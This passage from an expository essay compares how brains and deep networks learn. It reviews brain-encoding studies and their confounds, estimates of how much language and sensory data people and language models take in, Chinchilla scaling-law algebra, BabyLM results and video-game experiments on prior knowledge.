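Goldstein, Zada and colleagues made a similar case from electrode recordings in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They compared static embeddings, which represent a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears, with GPT-2's contextual embeddings, which depend on the words before it. The contextual embeddings predicted activity at more electrodes, but the static ones still predicted it at many.

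### What else can produce a high score

The near-perfect language scores depended on how researchers had divided the data. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. Earlier researchers had randomly split the sentences between a fitting set and a test set, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. Scans taken close together look alike partly because the signal drifts slowly, whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore score well just by identifying which passage a sentence comes from.

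To measure this leakage, the team built a predictor with no information about language, only which passage a scan belonged to and how close it was in time to the others. With random splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both passage-reading experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of GPT2-XL's fit. On the stories, it scored more than 100 times as high as GPT2-XL. When the team kept whole passages out of the fitting set, the GPT2-XL layers that had matched the brain best matched it worst. With whole stories kept out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the story recordings.

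Another puzzle was that untrained networks did well. In Schrimpf's study, GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which the researchers took as a sign that its architecture was already somewhat brain-like. After removing the leakage, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position in the passage explained 98 to 100% of the untrained network's fit to the reading scans. Even with random weights, each word's activity averages slightly above zero, so longer sentences have a larger total when the words are added up. GPT-2 also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same point in different passages look similar.

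The trained network's fit needed more explaining, but not much more. The table shows how much of it simpler features could account for as the team added them one at a time:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Adding static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Adding the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

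In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained network's fit. The brain signal that tracks position may well be important, since it probably reflects the brain building up the sentence's meaning. But a simple word counter could also predict this signal, so GPT2-XL's success in predicting it is poor evidence that the model builds up meaning in the same way. The datasets were also small, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might matter much more with many hours of recordings per person.

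*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparisons in vision have similar problems. Networks with very different architectures predict visual cortex about equally well, and even untrained ones often do fairly well. This may be partly because some networks spread their activity over more independent dimensions, which gives a regression more features with which to fit the brain data. Rankings also vary with the recordings used. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, one network ranked in the top ten on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with 0.245.

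Marin Dujmović, Bowers and others added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of a patch gave away the object's category. A network trained on these images learned to use the patches and largely ignore the objects. When the distances between patches mirrored the differences between the monkeys' neural responses to the categories, the network's similarity score with monkey IT cortex matched that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Other arrangements lowered the score. The experiment shows that a high score can come from the wrong features, but not how often this happens by accident.

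### Do larger language models still become more brain-like?

Early studies found that larger language models matched brain activity better, but recent results suggest that the improvement stops at a modest size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using fMRI scans of nine people listening to stories. In one family of models, increasing the size from 1.5 to 3 billion weights raised the ceiling-corrected score by 0.07, but increasing it from 3 to 14 billion brought no further gain.

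This plateau may come partly from the method. The team gave the models at most the previous 20 words as context, which could hide any advantage larger models have in following a long story. They also tested no models close to the size of today's leading ones. The plateau is therefore better evidence that this kind of test stops distinguishing between models at about 3 billion weights than that larger models have stopped becoming more brain-like.

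Some of the earlier improvement may have been an artefact too. Larger models have more units per layer, which gives the regression more predictors. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Measured against the untrained models, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed.

Reading behaviour gives a clearer sign of divergence. Schrimpf and colleagues found that better word predictors also predicted people's reading times better. But *Eyettention II* reports that two of the smallest transformers it tested, with about 110 million weights, predicted readers' eye movements better than larger ones did. This may be because large models have become much better than people at guessing the next word, so their predictions no longer show where a reader will be surprised and slow down. That explanation fits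 Branwen's observation that even GPT-2 appears to beat people at next-token prediction, and it counts against the idea that people and language models optimise the same quantity.

Other recent studies examine what the remaining match consists of. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain, in largely the same places for all three languages. But contextual embeddings did not consistently predict this activity better than static ones. The match hardly changed from layer to layer, and it did not depend on how well each layer predicted words. Yang and colleagues think the match mostly reflects stable information about word meanings, which the model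 preserves through all its layers.

Their finding about layers seems to conflict with *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, which reports that the order of the layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the order of activity over time in Broca's area, a language region. Both could be right, because Yang's scans captured one image every two seconds and would miss a sequence that occurs within a single word. In vision, Raugel and colleagues found an ordering in both space and time.

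*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. This reanalysis required a model's features to beat both simple baselines and scrambled versions of themselves, and none of 414 comparisons passed. But only 35 had a positive raw correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the reliable predictions that other groups report. The recordings and model features may have been too weak to reveal a real match, so the reanalysis is more useful as a warning about controls than as evidence that no match exists.

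A more selective design could avoid some of these problems. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six versions of a language model, each specialised in a different cognitive domain. For each brain system, it subtracts the six versions' average score, then ranks them by how much better they predict activity inside that system than outside it. This should largely cancel out anything that all six encode equally well, such as sentence length. The specialised models still tended to match the corresponding brain systems better.

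Two experiments changed the models themselves. Oota and colleagues compressed theirs, for example by storing the weights less precisely. This damaged the models' grasp of grammar and discourse but mostly preserved their match with the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) altered models to match brain recordings less well and found that they became worse at linguistic tasks. Together these results suggest that the matching features are useful for language, but that a model can lose important abilities with little change in its brain-match score. Neither experiment shows that the brain uses the matching features.

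### Models that fail psychologists' experiments

Bowers and colleagues think this approach tests the wrong thing. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands, although the two have entirely different mechanisms. They say researchers should change one thing at a time and see whether both systems respond the same way to learn whether they work alike.

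People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many vision networks rely on texture. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, people call it a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the texture of cats, so a network that relies on texture can still predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. Researchers also tested whether people and networks made errors on the same images, and found that agreement was close to chance for many networks. Agreement was higher for a network trained on 400 million images, but a substantial gap remained. Bowers and colleagues conclude that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of vision psychology.

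Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often match human accuracy by using different strategies, and report that the problem gets worse as networks become larger and more accurate. They blame training data and learning algorithms rather than deep networks in general. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, also accept much of the criticism, but would keep deep learning and test it on what vision evolved to do, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) are more optimistic, arguing that the large capacity of deep networks lets researchers study the overall organisation of the mind without losing sight of individual findings.

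Bowers and colleagues are right that controlled experiments are better evidence of a shared mechanism. But the psychological models they prefer, which explain many experiments, can't recognise an object in a photograph. Networks also pass some controlled tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that changing an image's energy separated confidence from accuracy in the same way in people and networks. The paper suggests that the cause may be the images themselves rather than anything specific to the networks. If so, passing a controlled experiment is not always evidence of a shared mechanism.

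### Similar representations from different learning rules

The "Platonic" hypothesis, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* applies, gives a general reason to expect representations to match even when learning rules differ. It holds that capable networks converge on similar representations because they all reflect the structure of the same data. Deep networks tend toward simple, efficient solutions, and the larger the network, the fewer such solutions fit the data. If brains are also under pressure to find simple, efficient solutions, they could develop similar representations.

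Different learning rules can produce the same representation. Suppose two inputs usually rise and fall together, taking the values (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) equally often. One learner has a single unit that follows a Hebbian rule, with the overall length of its weights held at 1. Its two weights settle at about 0.71 each, because the inputs vary most in that direction. A second learner uses backpropagation to reconstruct both inputs from a single middle unit, and the weights into that unit also end up equal, for the same reason. Apart from a possible difference in scale or sign, the two units respond identically to every input. They would therefore match perfectly on an encoding score or a similarity analysis, even though only the second learner computes errors and passes them backward.

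*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that a language model's representations could match the brain's even if the two have different learning objectives. Predicting the next word may be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain could find the same features while learning to do something else.

A score that stays high after the controls therefore supports the claim that brains and models arrive at partly similar representations, at least for the kind of input tested. The evidence is fairly good for object recognition and word meanings. It is weaker for how people combine words into sentences, because simple features explain so much of the fit. The scores give little support to the claim that brains and models both optimise next-word prediction, and almost none to the claim that they assign credit in similar ways.

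Representations could still provide evidence about learning rules if researchers chose tasks on which different rules lead to different results. In the example, suppose the learner has to report whether the first input is larger than the second. The Hebbian unit gives the same response, about 2.1, to (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it can't tell them apart, and more practice won't help. A network trained by backpropagation on that task would learn weights of opposite sign and distinguish the two pairs. To use this test on a brain, researchers would have to record its activity before and after it learned to rely on a small difference that hadn't mattered in its ordinary experience.

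## Count the data that people and models learn from

The difference between people and language models that is easiest to measure is how much language each of them takes in. Dwarkesh Podcast assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour on average. With 16 waking hours a day, an 18-year-old has met

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210\ \text{million words}$$

English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so this is roughly 280 million tokens. The podcast estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio depends on which person and which model we compare:

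| Person | Tokens met | Model's training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-year-old, 2,000 words an hour | 280 million | 15.1 trillion (K2-Horizon) | 54,000 |
| 18-year-old, 2,000 words an hour | 280 million | 33 trillion (DeepSeek) | 120,000 |
| The same person after ten years of heavy reading | 420 million | 33 trillion (DeepSeek) | 80,000 |
| 18-year-old, 500 words an hour | 70 million | 33 trillion (DeepSeek) | 470,000 |
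| 18-year-old, 2,000 words an hour | 280 million | 200 trillion (a high guess) | 710,000 |

Heavy reading here means two hours a day at 250 words a minute, which adds about 110 million words. The podcast's summary, "close to a million fold", is at the top of this range, and 50,000 is near the bottom. Reasonable guesses about how much people talk or read change the ratio by a few times at most.

What the data is used for matters more. A language model learns facts about nearly every subject, often in dozens of languages, so some of its extra data goes into knowledge that no one person acquires. A fairer comparison would measure how much data people and models need to learn the same skill. For some skills, such as basic grammar, the gap is much smaller.

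### Do the senses make up the difference?

A common objection is that children learn from far more than words: they see, hear and touch things all day, and most of what a word means to them comes from that experience. In an influential 2024 estimate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received more than a thousand terabytes through the eyes, over 50 times the size of a text collection of 10 trillion tokens.

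The figure for each fibre is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from cells in the guinea pig retina and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre instead of LeCun's 80. The podcast counts in tokens and arrives at tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses by adulthood. The three methods give very different answers for an 18-year-old:

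| Method | Sensory data by age 18 | Compared with 33 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rate, both eyes | 7,600 terabytes | 115 times as much |
| Koch's rate, one eye | 470 terabytes | 7 times as much |
| The podcast's token count, taken as 100 billion | 100 billion tokens | 330 times less |

(The first two rows store each token of text in two bytes. The second counts one eye because both eyes see mostly the same scene.)

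They disagree because most sensory data is repetitive. At Koch's rate, an hour in front of an unchanging wall delivers 4.5 gigabytes, although a sentence could describe nearly all of it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason. He notes that an image can usually be reduced to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle images well. Adding images to models' text training has also not made their loss fall much faster as the data grows. If we count a child's visual input, we should also count the images and video that frontier models train on.

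People born blind provide a more direct test. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the auditory nerve only about 30,000, so a person without sight lacks most of the data that LeCun counted. Yet blind people don't need many more words than sighted people or end up much less capable, so that data doesn't explain why people need so few words. In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 people born blind to sort animals by appearance. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture. They did worst on colour, the feature that sighted people find easiest to put into words, so they seemed to work out much of the rest from the kind of animal rather than from descriptions.

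The evidence from deaf people is harder to interpret. The podcast argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But signing is language, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of it. Branwen writes that deaf and blind people are "much worse at language tasks" while their fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) is often normal. That is also too sweeping, because deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth reach the usual language milestones at about the usual ages. Those who get no language they can perceive until later in childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar, because they lacked language rather than sound.

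Studies of deafblind people can't settle much. Helen Keller, the best-known case, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and many of the conditions that cause deafblindness before birth also affect the brain.

So the volume of sensory data probably doesn't explain the gap. Experience of the world could still matter, because a blind child still touches things, moves around and hears what happens next. A modest amount of such experience might teach as much as a lot of text.

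Children also choose what to look at and ask about, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer. Branwen doubts that this accounts for much, because children watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. These observations are informal, and the first is in some tension with his view, later in the essay, that repetition helps a learner generalise.

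### Would a bigger network need less data?

Larger language models learn more from each token than smaller ones. The human cortex has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, while DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and a frontier model has about 5 trillion, according to a guess from the podcast. If a synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 30 to 90 times larger than these models. Some neuroscientists think a synapse is equivalent to many weights. People may therefore need little data simply because their brains are so big.

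We can test this with a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with its help:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third from having too little data.

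The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so on a fixed budget, 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. Adding 1% to $N$ shrinks the size term by about $\alpha$ per cent of itself, and removing 1% from $D$ increases the data term by about $\beta$ per cent of itself. The best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, is where the two effects cancel:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

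At that point the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, so together they come to $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ times the data term. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves without raising the loss. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

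With the published exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, the factor is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need only about 8.5 times less data. The podcast makes the same argument without the algebra and gives a factor of about 10.

The published exponents contain an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made it worse. The corrected exponents reduce the factor to about 7.

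Other fits give similar or smaller numbers. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the Chinchilla law to results from a different collection of web text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object that the law treats the effects of size and data as independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, which lets each affect how much the other helps. Their law predicts losses better, but $k$ doesn't affect this calculation, because two models with the same sum have the same loss whatever the value of $k$.

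| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, an existing set of training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

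The Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, its loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, which is still nearly 700 times as many as an 18-year-old has encountered.

### What the calculation assumes

The factor of 7 or 8 applies only to models that start at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train a small model on far more data than that, because a small model takes less compute to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term is more than five times the data term, so an infinitely large model could match it with about 166 times less data, which is still 90 billion tokens.

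The formula is also least reliable when data is scarce relative to size, as it is for the brain. Besiroglu and colleagues left five results out of their main fit because the losses were much higher than the formula predicts. Those models had the fewest tokens per weight, less than 0.4, whereas a person has about two tokens per million synapses. Videau and colleagues likewise find that the Chinchilla law's errors grow to several per cent where size and data are most out of balance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 study, confirms the original advice on how to divide a training budget, but that advice concerns balanced models and doesn't show that the formula is reliable a million times further from balance.

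A deeper problem is that the calculation compares learners by their loss on text. For a model with 150 trillion weights trained on 280 million tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 3.5, which means the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 3%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. But people also seem to be worse than even GPT-2 at guessing the next token. A brain could therefore fit the formula reasonably well as a predictor of text and still be intelligent, if what makes people intelligent has little effect on the average loss.

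According to the algebra, making today's models bigger would not bring their data needs anywhere near a person's if they were still trained in the usual way on the usual objective. A different way of training large models might, so the algebra does not support the podcast's broader conclusion that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

### Branwen's proposal

Branwen suspects that current models memorise too much, and thinks larger models could solve this, but only with a different kind of training. In his view, memorised facts and statistical shortcuts lower the loss quickly, so training stops near a solution that works well on familiar examples but fails on unusual ones. He thinks the solution that generalises is much further away and that ordinary training never reaches it.

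His main evidence is an effect called grokking. A small network trained on an arithmetic problem soon gets every training example right but nearly every new example wrong. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes starts getting the new examples right. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes this more likely. Memorising takes large, precise weights, so constant shrinking favours a simpler rule that covers all the cases.

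*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes doing this to a whole language model. The network would be deep and narrow, with more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion. It would train on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible and to make memorising them of little use. The step size would rise and fall in cycles, so that large steps throw the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title) and small ones let it settle into a better one. Branwen expects such a model to forget most of what it read and to score poorly on ordinary tests until late in training.

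He likes the idea partly because it would explain many oddities of people. Children develop in spurts, with periods of strange mistakes, much as a model's loss jumps whenever the step size rises. Adults remember little of early childhood. Sleep might act like weight decay, since one theory holds that synapses grow stronger during the day and the sleeping brain scales them back. These analogies are loose, and each of the oddities has other explanations.

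Nobody has trained a language model of that size in this way, but Branwen suggests tests that need less compute. One uses arithmetic, where models of GPT-4's generation still made odd mistakes. Researchers would hold out the hardest problems, perhaps one in a thousand, and train small models on the rest with many schedules. They would then look for a schedule that changes the exponent of the scaling law on the hard problems, even if it does worse on average. If they found one, they could examine the network to see whether it had learned a real method of adding instead of a collection of tricks.

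The second test is image recognition on pictures chosen to confuse standard networks. The third and most distinctive test trains a small network on an unusual schedule, then checks whether barely visible changes to an image still fool it. Most researchers would not expect the schedule to prevent this, but Branwen's theory predicts that it might, so a clear success would be strong evidence for the theory.

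A failure would be less informative, because he expects a catapulted model to look like a failed one until near the end. A defender could always say that the researchers had stopped too soon, so a fair test would require agreement in advance on how much training is enough.

### Pretraining when data is scarce

Some recent experiments try parts of this recipe for practical reasons. Computing power for pretraining is growing about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text is growing only about 3%, so developers want to get more out of each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power but just 200 million tokens, which is close to the number a person encounters by adulthood.

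Repeating the data helped at first but then made the model worse at predicting new text. Enlarging the model also stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. With much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the standard setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Extrapolating to infinite size, the researchers estimated a loss of 3.43, against 3.75 for the best standard model. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much data to reach 3.43.

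Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. Extrapolating to unlimited models of unlimited size gave an estimated loss of 3.17 and a 5.17-fold saving in data. Five models of 1.4 billion weights each achieved a 3.75-fold saving without extrapolation. One small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't depend on running many models.

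In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) came closer to Branwen's recipe. They trained models with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. The step size rose and fell every two passes through the data, while weight decay moved in the opposite direction. At the end of each cycle, they saved a copy of the model and trained the next one partly to match its predictions. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most. After 960 passes in total, the combination did as well as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much data.

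The result gives some support to the idea that large networks can learn more from little data. It is weak evidence for catapulting, because the loss improved gradually and much of the benefit came from combining models. Averaging eight ordinary models had already reduced the data needed by a factor of 10. The networks were also far smaller than Branwen's proposal implies, with 18 weights per token instead of at least 77,000.

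These savings look small beside the gap. If DeepSeek's model achieved a 12.9-fold saving, it would still need 2.6 trillion tokens, about 9,000 times as many as a person gets. The models that Mandal and colleagues trained were also weak. Their best combination correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

### What models learn from child-sized data

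In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. A child has heard roughly 50 million words by age five, when most of the grammar is in place. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like.

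The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three contests and related work. The best model scored 0.81 after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 0.9, and a majority vote among them scores 0.96.

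Models can come fairly close to people on everyday grammar when trained on a similar number of words. They learn most of that grammar from the first 10 million words, and the next 90 million add little. The trillions of tokens in ordinary pretraining mostly teach models things other than everyday grammar.

The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "the boy who is smiling can run" into a question, English speakers move the second helping verb to the front and ask, "can the boy who is smiling run?" A learner using the simpler rule of moving the first one would say, "is the boy who smiling can run?" Children rarely hear examples that show this rule is wrong, yet they learn the right one. Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat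 chance on question formation, and more data did not help.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contest doesn't support the claim that language models have proved Chomsky wrong, because the models that master these constructions were trained on far more words than any child encounters. They also conclude that the contest doesn't prove him right.

The comparison with children has several weak points, and most of them flatter the models:

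- The winning entries learn largely by filling in missing words, using the words on both sides. A listener hears only what came before. The best model that predicted only the next word scored 0.75 on 100 million words.
- Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of reading. The organisers defended repetition on the ground that people can return to their memories, but nobody knows how much a child learns in that way.
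- Much of the text is nothing like what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first contest's text was realistic for a child. One of the 2025 winners used no speech addressed to children at all.

Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as much text from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, since a child's surroundings should affect a good model of a child. That inference is weak because BLiMP mostly tests grammar that appears in any kind of English. Results from other languages may help. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in the 2026 contest that covers Dutch and Chinese alongside English.

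None of these models took visual input. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on what one child saw and heard, recorded by a camera the child wore on some days between the ages of six and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the child's waking life and included roughly 250,000 spoken words. The network learned only to match words with video frames.

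The network then had to pick the picture that matched a word, such as "ball", "crib" or "stairs", from a set of four. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 67% on the same test. The network's accuracy fell to 35% on photographs of objects it had never seen in the child's home.

The experiment makes it less likely that children need special inborn knowledge to connect common nouns with things, since a general-purpose network learned to do so from a small sample of one child's experience. But most of the gap between children and models remains. By 25 months, many children combine words into short sentences, and they easily recognise a new ball or a new set of stairs. The network did worst at recognising new examples like these.

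## Compare learners that start with similar knowledge

Comparing how much training data an experienced person and a blank network use can't separate the effect of better learning from that of prior knowledge. To separate them, researchers have to make the learners' starting points more similar. They can take useful knowledge away from people, build it into a machine, or let both gather general experience before the task begins. Video games suit this work because researchers can easily measure practice time and change one feature of a game while leaving the rest alone.

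### The Frostbite comparison

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, used the 1983 Atari game Frostbite to argue that people and deep networks learn differently. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding hazards, and must get inside before time runs out. DQN, a DeepMind network, learned the game from the screen pixels and the score. It played for the equivalent of 924 hours and revisited each recorded frame about eight times, but scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer achieved after about two hours of practice. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the gamer's score, but after two hours it was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

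Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play of the game on YouTube, and both beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

Lake and colleagues think people can do this because of knowledge and abilities they already have. Intuitive physics leads a new player to expect that floes are solid and that objects don't vanish. Intuitive psychology leads them to suspect that an expert who keeps dodging bears has a reason to. The player then builds a causal model of the game, in which landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and a finished igloo ends the level. Compositionality, the ability to combine familiar ideas into new ones, lets them build this model from concepts such as jumping and shelter. The causal model also lets people switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while DQN would need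 retraining for each one.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the person and the network were doing different tasks, since the person had years of relevant experience and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues agreed, saying that people never start from scratch and that this is the secret of their success. They left open whether the knowledge is inborn or learned. The nearly 500-fold difference in practice time combines the effect of the learning rule with the effect of everything the person already knew, so it doesn't show that people have a better learning rule.

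### Taking knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much some of that knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed the game's appearance while keeping the layout, rules and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each main version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

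| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
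| Decoy blocks hid which places contained objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual cue were missing | 20 | 40 |

General expectations mattered more than specific facts. Players lost more time when they couldn't locate the objects than when they couldn't identify them. Specific facts still helped them work out the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone got the key before reaching the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did.

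Even in the hardest version, players knew a great deal. They knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. Both helped, because players took longer to finish the normal game, about three minutes, when the researchers turned gravity sideways or reversed the keys. Players also knew that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right often means progress. The researchers built one more version with no visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

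Masking might have just made the screen harder to read, so the team also tested a reinforcement learning agent that got extra reward for curiosity. They made similar changes to a smaller game, because the full one was too big for the agents of the time. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which gives even an untrained network some built-in knowledge.

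These results allow a rough division of the gap. On a small game with normal graphics, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300. Removing the visual cues slowed people about 11-fold on the larger game. If it would slow them as much on the small one, the ratio falls to about 120:

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{3{,}000 \times 11} \approx 120$$

The true effect of the cues is probably larger than a factor of 11, because many players gave up on the hardest version, and those who quit were probably the slowest. The remaining factor of 120 reflects the knowledge players still had, any advantage in how they learn, and the weakness of a 2017 agent. Without the cues, people still took only 20 minutes to finish a game that the agents couldn't solve at all. The experiment shows that prior knowledge helps a lot, but it doesn't show that people without it learn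 no better than machines.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another of the team's games, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden elsewhere. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

### Building knowledge into a machine

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tried the opposite correction. Their agent, EMPA, is built to assume that a game contains objects, that some of them move by themselves or have goals, and that contact between them has effects such as pushing or destroying. It tracks which rules best explain what it has observed, plans how to test the rules it is unsure of, and then plans how to win.

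They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games and measured how many levels each player won and how quickly:

$$\kappa = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{n}{s}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels the player won, $N$ is the number of levels in the game, and $s$ is the number of steps the player took.

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins only two, in 250,000 steps, scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. EMPA's scores were within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games and higher than people's on about two thirds. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

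But EMPA had more help than a person gets. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It also described rules in the language the games' designers had used, so the correct rules were always among its possible hypotheses. With only ten kinds of object there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games, but 125 yes-or-no observations would be enough to identify the right one if each halved the possibilities.

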